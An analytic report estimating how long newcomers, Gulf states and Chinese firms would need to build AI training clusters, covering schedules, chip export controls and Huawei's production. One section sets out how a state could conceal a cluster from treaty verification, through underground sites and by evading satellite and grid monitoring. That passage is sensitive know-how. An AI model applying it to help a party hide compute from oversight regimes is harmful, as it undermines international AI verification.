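This estimate is for the smaller target in a converted factory with on-site gas generation, and it uses the middle of each range from the previous sections. The chips take 7.5 months and installation takes 1.5, so the first chain lasts nine months. Power takes 6.5 months, so the second chain lasts eight with installation. Finding a factory and getting permits takes four months and converting it takes eight, so the third chain lasts twelve. The three chains run in parallel, so the cluster opens after twelve months. The same steps would take more than two years if done one after another.

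The completion date depends on the building here, but the chips arrive only three months before it is ready. A newcomer that matched the four-month conversion of Colossus 1 would finish its building after eight months and then wait another month for the chips.

Schedules made from middle values are slightly too short, because the cluster isn't ready until the last chain finishes. If three chains each had a 50% chance of finishing by month twelve, and their delays were unrelated, all three would finish by then only one time in eight. The effect is smaller when one chain is clearly the longest. If every duration within the ranges used here is equally likely, the middle estimate rises from 12 months to about 12.6.

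### Three schedules

The table estimates the number of months from the decision to build a cluster until it is ready for training. The estimates combine the ranges for the individual steps and are not published forecasts.

| Schedule | Target | Low | Middle | High | Binding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | Smaller | 3 | 14 | 20 | Finding a free cluster |
| Lease | Larger | 14 | 28 | 36 | Landlord's construction |
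| Converted building, on-site gas | Smaller | 8 | 12 | 16 | Site and conversion |
| Converted building, on-site gas | Larger | 20 | 26 | 32 | Site and construction |
| Empty site, full Texas grid connection | Smaller | 37 | 44 | 50 | Grid connection |
| Empty site, full Texas grid connection | Larger | 37 | 50 | 62 | Grid connection |

The three-month estimate for leasing assumes that a finished cluster becomes available, as Colossus 1 did, and allows one month for talks and two for preparation. Otherwise the tenant has to sign 12 to 18 months ahead, as other tenants do, and then test the network. The low figure for the larger target requires a landlord with an almost complete gigawatt site and no tenant, which would be rare.

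A developer on empty land could also use gas, which would shorten the time to 22–36 months for the smaller target and 34–48 months for the larger. Construction would then determine the total time. With an interruptible grid connection, the smaller target would take 25–38 months. The larger target would take no longer than with gas, because the buildings would take longer than the connection.

Newer chips make the slow schedules a little easier because they need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that a planned site in Abu Dhabi will have 2.02 million H100e on 1,000 MW of IT power in early 2028, or about half a kilowatt per H100e. A buyer whose power arrived that late could reach the larger target with roughly 500 MW.

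### Comparison with sites already built

The conversion estimates are based mostly on the two Memphis sites. The table adds time for a newcomer's inexperience and for finding a building and getting permits.

Early reports about Colossus 2 were too optimistic. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that the site had 200 MW running six months after xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025 and could reach a gigawatt three months later. Epoch dates the first working chips to October 19, 2025, and the gigawatt to between April and June 2026.

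Two neocloud sites may be closer to what an ordinary newcomer would manage. In Epoch AI's data, CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, took 14 months to go from zero in December 2024 to about 130,000 H100e in February 2026. Lake Mariner in New York, where Fluidstack owns the chips, took 20 months to reach 110,000, longer than the high estimate of 16 months. Either company may have been able to build faster.

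These records don't show whether the grid schedule is right. Abilene and New Carlisle each opened a first stage 16 months after work began on empty land, but Epoch AI counts from the start of construction, and developers have often arranged their power by then. Abilene also planned to start on gas and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI. Projects that never got power are missing from the list of finished sites.

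A site opens only when its building, chips and power are all ready, so the building times include some waiting for chips and power. Construction may therefore be the slowest step less often than the table implies.

### A growing record and a shrinking requirement

A newcomer that aims to match today's record will fall short of the record by the time its cluster opens. If the record doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/7) during a build of T months. Colossus 2 took 15.5 months to reach a million H100e, and over a build of that length the record would grow to 4.6 times the size the newcomer aimed for.

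The trend cannot continue for long, however. If it continued over the 26 months of the middle conversion schedule, the record would grow thirteenfold, from Colossus 2's latest 1.475 million H100e to about 19 million, which is nearly all the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had sold worldwide through 2025.

Forecasts for individual sites are much lower. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the next clear record in October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site in Texas would reach two million H100e. Extending the trend from Colossus 2's June figure would have given about five million by then. The next record may come sooner, because Epoch later estimated that a third building at Colossus 2 would open in February 2027, which could take that site to about 2.2 million. Epoch's June forecast also put Meta's Hyperion site at 3.7 million by January 2028. A newcomer that opened a site with a million H100e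 in early 2029 would probably have at most a quarter of the largest site's capacity.

Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs one million H100e today will need 100,000 in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3).

Published estimates of this rate vary a lot. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction each year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Across this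 range, a tenfold reduction takes 1.4 to 4.4 years.

The average may also overstate the gain for a small cluster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the improvement it could explain came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, and that progress for small models had been much slower.

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a rival that wants one particular capability may gain little from the larger cluster. Suppose a model takes 145 days to train on a million H100e with today's methods, and the rival learns of every improvement as it appears. On the middle conversion schedule, the rival opens the smaller cluster in month 12. It does best to wait until month 16 for better methods, then train for 11 months and finish in month 27. The larger cluster opens in month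 26 and needs only two weeks, so it finishes less than a month sooner at about ten times the cost.

This result depends on how fast methods improve. At 1.7-fold a year, the smaller cluster would finish about a year after the larger one. A rival that cannot learn the new methods would finish even later. The improvements would not help a rival catch up with the newest models, because the leading developers apply them too, on bigger clusters.

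### Money as a limit

The larger target's $31–48 billion cost averages $1.2–1.8 billion a month over 26 months. According to Epoch AI's cost breakdown, about a third of the total goes to things other than IT hardware. The owner has to spend most of that $10–15 billion before the chips arrive and the cluster can start earning revenue.

Lenders will therefore probably want to see a chip allocation, a power contract and a paying customer before they commit. A newcomer that depends on them might lose three to six months before it could place firm orders, which would lengthen the whole schedule. A company or treasury that already has the cash avoids this delay.

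Financing is a more serious limit on a program of many sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* lists financing and equipment procurement among the challenges for the $500 billion Stargate program, which would cost 10 to 16 times as much as the larger target. Even a well-funded program can face local resistance. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and OpenAI's Michigan site faces opposition.

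### What can a government speed up?

A government can shorten the site search and permitting by waiving its own permits and offering land it already owns. In July 2025, for example, the US Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centers. In the conversion schedule, these measures could save the two to six months allotted to the site search and permits. On empty land, they could save six to twelve months, but only if construction, rather than the grid connection, determines the finish date.

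Emergency powers can also move a project up a queue. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government might require Nvidia or an American transformer maker to fill its order first. If the project received 15 percent of Nvidia's output, the chips for the larger target would arrive over about five months. On the conversion schedule, the cluster would not open sooner, because the building would not be ready.

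Such orders redistribute scarce equipment without adding to it, and they have little force abroad. The US government cannot simply order SK Hynix in South Korea to make more memory. Public money can pay for extra shifts, spare equipment and new factories, but new factories open too late to help a project that starts now. Even if it waived every permit, a government would have little reason to expect a million H100e in much less than the 16 months Colossus 2 took.

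### The case of Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates combines state money, land and power planning in one project, Stargate UAE. G42, a state-backed AI company, is building the one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. At the launch in May 2025, the partners expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026 (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, 2025).

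Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at the site to June 9, 2025. It projects 253,000 H100e by December 2026, 18 months after clearing began, and a full gigawatt by January 2028, 31 months after. The site would pass a million H100e between those dates, probably no earlier than mid-2027, because Epoch saw no clear sign of further buildings in November 2025 and expects each to take a year and a half. Abilene moved at a similar pace, so state backing does not seem to have sped up construction.

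Even these dates are uncertain, since Epoch's latest image of the site is a year old. An executive at a state-owned AI company says work "never stopped" during the war with Iran, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first phase as almost finished. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called its progress unclear.

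The state's advantage is clearer in electricity. State-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together, according to The National. Two of them are building a one-gigawatt gas plant to supply data centers. Another project combines solar panels and batteries to deliver a gigawatt around the clock from 2027. Running at its full one gigawatt, Stargate would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, or 5 percent of what the country consumed in 2025. A newcomer in Texas might wait three to five years for a connection of that size.

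Chips were harder to get, because the UAE needed US permission to buy them. In November 2025 the US government let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 88,000 H100e, less than even the smaller target. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) cites a TrendForce estimate that the first 200 MW would take about 100,000 chips.

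BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, removed the license requirement for G42 and its cloud company Core42 in July 2026, 14 months after the two governments agreed on a framework. Most of that wait overlapped with construction, so it may have delayed the project little or not at all. If Nvidia had already set the remaining 65,000 chips aside, they could have arrived by the fall. If it had to start from blank wafers, part of the first phase might have to wait until mid-2027.

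The exemption may not last. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) requires G42 and Core42 to become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they did not know what would satisfy this condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the companies (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026).

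Almost 90 percent of Stargate UAE's projected computing capacity would arrive after the deadline. But the rule also exempts eight US companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, so an American partner could perhaps own the chips. The US government has also become more willing to allow chip exports to the region. On November 23 it approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, two thirds of them for data centers that American companies own (Wilkins, *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*).

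War could delay the later phases more than licensing could. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. Emirati officials now plan to spread the rest of the 5 GW campus that includes Stargate over several sites, and may put some of it underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Each site will need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

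### How much time would secrecy add?

The location of Stargate UAE was not public when Iran's armed forces released a video in April 2026 that showed it on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters.

A rival can hide a data center's purpose much more easily than it can hide the building. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know who is using the computing power inside. A company that openly built a cloud data center and secretly trained a model there would lose almost no construction time.

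Hiding the building is harder, but satellites may give little warning of a conversion. The chillers at Colossus 2 were in place on September 8, 2025, six weeks before Epoch AI's date for the first working chips. Land clearing had given more than seven months' notice, but a builder with enough paved space might not need to clear any. Epoch also finds many of its sites through company announcements, news and social media before studying the images, so its success with publicized projects is weak evidence of how quickly it would find one that nobody had mentioned.

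A cluster of the smaller size would also be hard to tell apart from other facilities. It would draw about 130 MW if it used H100s, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and notes that smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw steady power. Monitoring the grid requires the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a cluster would refuse. The traffic typical of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, where outside monitoring would not pick it up.

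Investigators would therefore need other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining images with suppliers' records, social media posts and inspections of suspect sites. The builder also faces a risk from its workers, since a large site needs thousands of them and any might talk. Standard US government background checks can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

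A state could build the cluster underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100e is technically feasible but would take considerable extra time and money, mainly because technicians could not easily reach failed hardware. Repairs would be much easier in mines or excavated caverns.

Nobody appears to have measured the delay. For the smaller target in an existing mine or bunker, a reasonable guess is 6 to 18 months for vetting, ventilation, and hiding the power supply and waste heat. Adding that to the conversion schedule gives 14 to 34 months. A state could shorten this by using workers who already have clearances. The larger target would release about a gigawatt of heat, which would be very hard to conceal at one site. Splitting it among ten hidden sites would reduce the heat at each,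 but the state would need more workers and suppliers and would have to train models across all ten sites.

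## What may Chinese companies buy from the United States?

A Chinese developer with money, land and power cannot place the chip orders assumed so far, because US export controls keep Nvidia's current accelerators out of China. Since January 2026 the US government has been willing to license an older accelerator, the H200, but few H200s had reached mainland companies when Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. A legal order now depends on both the US and Chinese governments, and neither has said when orders might go ahead.

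### How the controls work

BIS sets performance thresholds, and an exporter needs a license to send China a chip that exceeds them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 16,000.

A license requirement can amount to a ban or only a delay, depending on how BIS reviews applications. BIS refuses nearly all applications under a presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, it considers each buyer and how the buyer plans to use the chips.

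The US government also restricts sales to specific companies. A supplier normally needs a license to sell even fairly ordinary US technology to a company on BIS's Entity List, such as Huawei. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it links to the Chinese military, but being on that list does not by itself block a chip sale.

The controls also cover chips made outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan with American software and machinery, and the United States claims authority over certain foreign products made that way. Nvidia therefore cannot avoid the rules by shipping from Taiwan, and Huawei cannot simply hire TSMC to make its most advanced designs.

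### Chips designed to fit the rules

The first broad controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which matched the peak speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. An H800 therefore counts as one H100e, although its slower links can leave it waiting for data in a large training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

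In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which ended sales of both chips. It also tightened the limits for weaker chips and, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop*, extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies overseas. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under one of the new limits. Its memory was faster than the H100's, so it was better suited to running models than to training them.

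The US government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025. In August it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

| Chip | When Chinese companies could buy it | H100e per chip | Chips for smaller target | Chips for larger target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 0.32 | 320,000 | 3.2 million |
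| H800 | spring 2023 to October 2023 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| H20 | early 2024 to April 2025, then by license from August 2025 | 0.15 | 670,000 | 6.7 million |
| H200 | by license in 2026, until Nvidia stopped shipping | 1 | 100,000 | 1 million |

None of these chips stayed freely available for much more than a year. A newcomer outside China would need 12 to 20 months to receive the chips for the larger target, so a Chinese buyer could not assume that the rules would stay the same from its order to the final delivery.

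Chinese companies may still buy weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If each card has a TPP just under 4,800, the order could provide up to 0.9 million H100e, nearly the larger target. However, the cards would make a poor training cluster. Since April 2025, chips that match the H20's memory or link speed have also needed a license, so these cards must be slower than the H20 on both. They would also cost at least $39,000 per H100e, more than an H200.

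### The H200 rule

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the detailed conditions in January. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them.

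The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. This condition is hard to meet for newly made H200s since, according to IFP, making more of them would almost certainly reduce the supply of newer chips. It is easier to meet for H200s that Nvidia already has in stock.

The buyer also cannot be a military user or a company on the Entity List, and it has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. If it rents out computing power, it needs BIS's approval to share the weights of a model trained on the chips with users not named in the license. A developer could still train a frontier model for its own use.

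An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment in the United States. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026), so an H200 made in Taiwan has to go to the United States before it can go to China.

Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges a tariff when the chips enter the country. At the reported prices of $27,000 to $34,000 per chip, the tariff is about $7,000 to $8,500 per chip. If Nvidia passed all of it on to buyers, the smaller target would cost as much as $0.85 billion more.

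The rule also caps exports of each product to China and Macau at half the volume that American customers have received for use in the United States. By one estimate, American customers have bought about 2 million H200s, which would allow about a million for China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the limit at about 900,000.

The cap can grow only a little, because few customers still buy this generation of chips. Customers worldwide bought 23,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of these had been H200s sold to American customers, they would have raised the cap by fewer than 12,000 chips. A single Chinese company that received every chip the cap allows would therefore only just reach the larger target.

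Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, defended the rule by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Critics replied that the chips would help China modernize its military and reduce the American lead in AI.

### What the US approved and what arrived

House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast released the license records on November 19, 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that companies had applied to export 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved 879,868. The approvals came close to the estimated cap. Nearly all must have been for H200s, since AMD had sold only about 79,200 MI325Xs by late 2025 and the cap would limit its exports to roughly half of that.

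Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips, 50,000 more than the smaller target. Nvidia had applied to send Tencent 445,000. Alibaba was approved for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

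Most other buyers could not have reached the smaller target alone. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that the US government had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Tencent's higher figure may combine licenses for several subsidiaries.

Far fewer chips arrived. None had arrived by mid-May, and on July 14 Kessler told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the two companies took their first deliveries in August. One of CNA's sources said several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each by early November, while two others said about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

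The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is enough to buy 70,000 to 90,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost $16–20 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet completed the sale of most of the Hong Kong chips, or the sources' estimate was too high.

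On November 17, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Nvidia has not explained why or said whether it will resume shipments.

### Why Beijing held purchases back

American officials blame the Chinese government for the lack of sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that Beijing was trying to keep its companies' investment focused on domestic chips. Trump gave a similar account after meeting Xi Jinping in May. By then, Chinese companies that had ordered H200s earlier in the year had told Nvidia they could not complete the purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

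These officials have an interest in blaming the other side, but the Reuters reporting largely supports them. One source told Reuters that the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, but that an unspecified change on the American side had also contributed.

Beijing has good reasons to be cautious. Every H200 a Chinese company buys is a potential lost sale for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which need the revenue to pay for development. Washington has also repeatedly cut off chips it had allowed, so a company that builds its software around Nvidia's products could lose its supplier again. Some analysts instead see Beijing's refusals as a way to bargain for better chips. The US did offer the much faster H200 after Beijing turned down the H20, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for this.

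In July officials relaxed the policy slightly. They told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, while encouraging them to run finished models on Chinese processors. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to CNA, citing The Information. If one developer received all of them, it could still build a cluster almost twice the size of the smaller target.

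According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong reportedly lacks the electricity to run the chips. At Colossus 1's 1.4 kW per H100e, 600,000 H100e would need 840 MW of IT power.

### Could a subsidiary abroad buy the newer chips?

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. For example, an exporter needs a license to sell Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's Singapore office. BIS says this requirement has applied continuously since November 2023. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that companies "must continue to obtain an export license".

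The doubt arose from a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. This rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and moved the existing requirement for Chinese subsidiaries to another part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but took another 18 months to formally replace it. Some exporters therefore wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

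An anonymous memo that circulated in Washington two days before the guidance claimed that a gap in the rules left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. According to Tech Times's account of a Bloomberg report, Trump administration officials then argued among themselves about whether the gap had existed and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

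The H200 rule, issued four months before the memo, gives BIS some support because it kept a presumption of denial for companies with Chinese parents, including those located outside China. But the rule describes how BIS reviews an application, which does not settle whether an exporter had to apply. Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months, although only a year passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance.

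There appears to be no public count of the chips that subsidiaries bought that year. Any they bought would add to Chinese companies' computing capacity abroad, but a buyer starting now could not rely on the same argument.

### The position after the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US announced new limits on chip sales to foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. No agreement on chips was announced. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned chips. Beijing had threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the new limits.

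The two governments' trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Policy could change at either point. In a Fox News interview described by Head Topics, Trump suggested he might let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, once newer chips have surpassed them. On that timetable, Chinese developers would get them in late 2028 or 2029, about four years after the first customers did.

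### What a legal order does to the lead time

The first H200 deliveries came in August 2026, eight months after Nvidia filed its application for Tencent on December 19, 2025. A company that received 10,000 chips in three months would need two and a half years to collect 100,000 at the same rate. By November, those shipments had stopped.

An agreement between the two governments could make the wait much shorter. If 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong, trucks could carry enough for the smaller target across the border within weeks. A company with a finished building and power could then have its cluster working in two to four months, sooner than most newcomers outside China could get new chips. The Hong Kong stock would cover only 60 percent of the larger target.

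Beijing might also want to pool several companies' chips at one developer. The US government treats this as a transfer within China and reviews it under a presumption of denial. Beijing could order the transfer anyway, but it would risk losing later shipments.

The H200's age matters less to a Chinese buyer than its uncertain delivery date. A cluster of 100,000 H200s would need about 55 MW more IT power than one as efficient as Colossus 2, but China can supply the extra power more easily than the United States can. A developer could manage the extra power and the larger number of chips if it knew when the chips would arrive. Without a date, it has to decide whether to leave a powered building empty or fill it with something else.

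## How fast can China equip clusters with its own chips?

A Chinese developer that cannot get H200s will most likely use accelerators from Huawei, the country's leading chip designer. Huawei's chips can meet the smaller target, since one campus in Inner Mongolia already seems to hold more than 100,000 H100e of them. The larger target exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total production in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

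### Processors from two manufacturers

Huawei's Ascend accelerators need the same two main parts as Nvidia's, a processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US export controls bar foreign suppliers from providing either, so Huawei has depended partly on stockpiles.

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, uses two dies, so the stock was enough for at most about 1.45 million of these chips. SemiAnalysis expected the dies to run out by mid-2026.

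SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now has to supply the processors. It cannot buy the newest lithography machines, so it uses older ones, exposing each layer several times to print fine patterns, which is slower and riskier. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometer dies work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

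These defects probably explain why Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950, its 2026 chip. Each die measures about 400 square millimeters, down from 665. If defects fall at random and 26 percent of the larger dies work, then about 44 percent of the smaller ones do (0.26^(400/665)). More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer yields nearly three times as many working dies. But the 950 is slower, at 0.5 H100e compared with 0.76 for the 910C.

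SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, chips that SMIC started in December 2026 would be ready around August 2027.

It is less clear whether SMIC limits the total. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, because Ascend chips needed only a small share of its advanced capacity. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) relays a more recent Reuters report that SMIC's slow expansion is still a constraint. Both could be right, since Huawei now shares SMIC's production lines with several growing Chinese rivals.

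### Why memory is scarcer

Chinese companies had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, after Washington announced controls on HBM but before it began enforcing them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the whole stockpile could supply 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers and phones), is the main domestic replacement. It has trouble making HBM because each stack needs many good dies, and thinning and bonding them ruins some stacks. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) assume that 35 percent of dies are usable and that 70 percent of stacks survive assembly, which leaves about 25 percent of the potential output.

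CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. The company made 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and its stock-market prospectus lists no HBM project. Wang and colleagues still expect the government to push it toward HBM.

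As of November, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, a newer type, to several chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. CXMT's yield was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. An HBM packaging plant in Shanghai is due by year-end.

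### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 chip production by adding up the memory Huawei can get from each source. The table converts the chip counts to H100e.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
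| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The table's rows total 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e by Epoch's count. The 950PR accounts for almost half of that computing power, but its memory has only 40 percent of the 950DT's bandwidth. Huawei designed it for the part of running a model that depends least on memory, so it would make a poor training chip. The other three rows add up to about 490,000 H100e, half the larger target.

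Without foreign HBM, output would be far smaller. Epoch finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei would have using only Chinese HBM. Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total lead in computing power is nearly 200 times. By 2028, the gap in usable HBM shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, which leaves a total lead of about 100 times. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would then be about a million H100e a year, just enough for one cluster of the larger size.

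Epoch also modeled an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026. In that scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Huawei's roadmap relies on LogicFolding, a method of stacking processor layers to make up for SMIC's coarser patterns. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, and by 2031 Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack finer layers in 2028.

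SemiAnalysis and Epoch differ little on how many chips China could equip with its own HBM. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 3.8 million H100e, if it had enough HBM for all its processors. Without foreign HBM, they expected only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch's figure for chips using Chinese HBM is 240,000. Epoch also uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

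CXMT may already be behind that forecast, because it had no volume production in November. Huawei's next chip won't help much. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, Huawei has moved the Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but carries 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch expects Huawei to ship in 2026, so Huawei would get a third less computing power from the same supply of HBM.

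### How long would one developer wait?

Chip supply will be tight in 2027 for a developer starting in December 2026, because the stockpiles will be nearly gone and CXMT will still be expanding. If output of chips using Chinese HBM grows at a steady rate between Epoch's estimates for 2026 and 2028, it will be about 350,000 H100e in 2027. The table uses that figure for 2027 and a million H100e a year from 2028 on.

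| Share of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM | Smaller target (100,000 H100e) | Larger target (1,000,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 20 months | more than 10 years |
| 25 percent | 13 months | 56 months |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 32 months |
| 100 percent | 3 to 4 months | 20 months |

Growth after 2028 would shorten the longest waits considerably, and smuggled HBM would shorten all of them. But these waits are counted from the first delivery, which could come eight months after the order if SMIC has to start with blank wafers.

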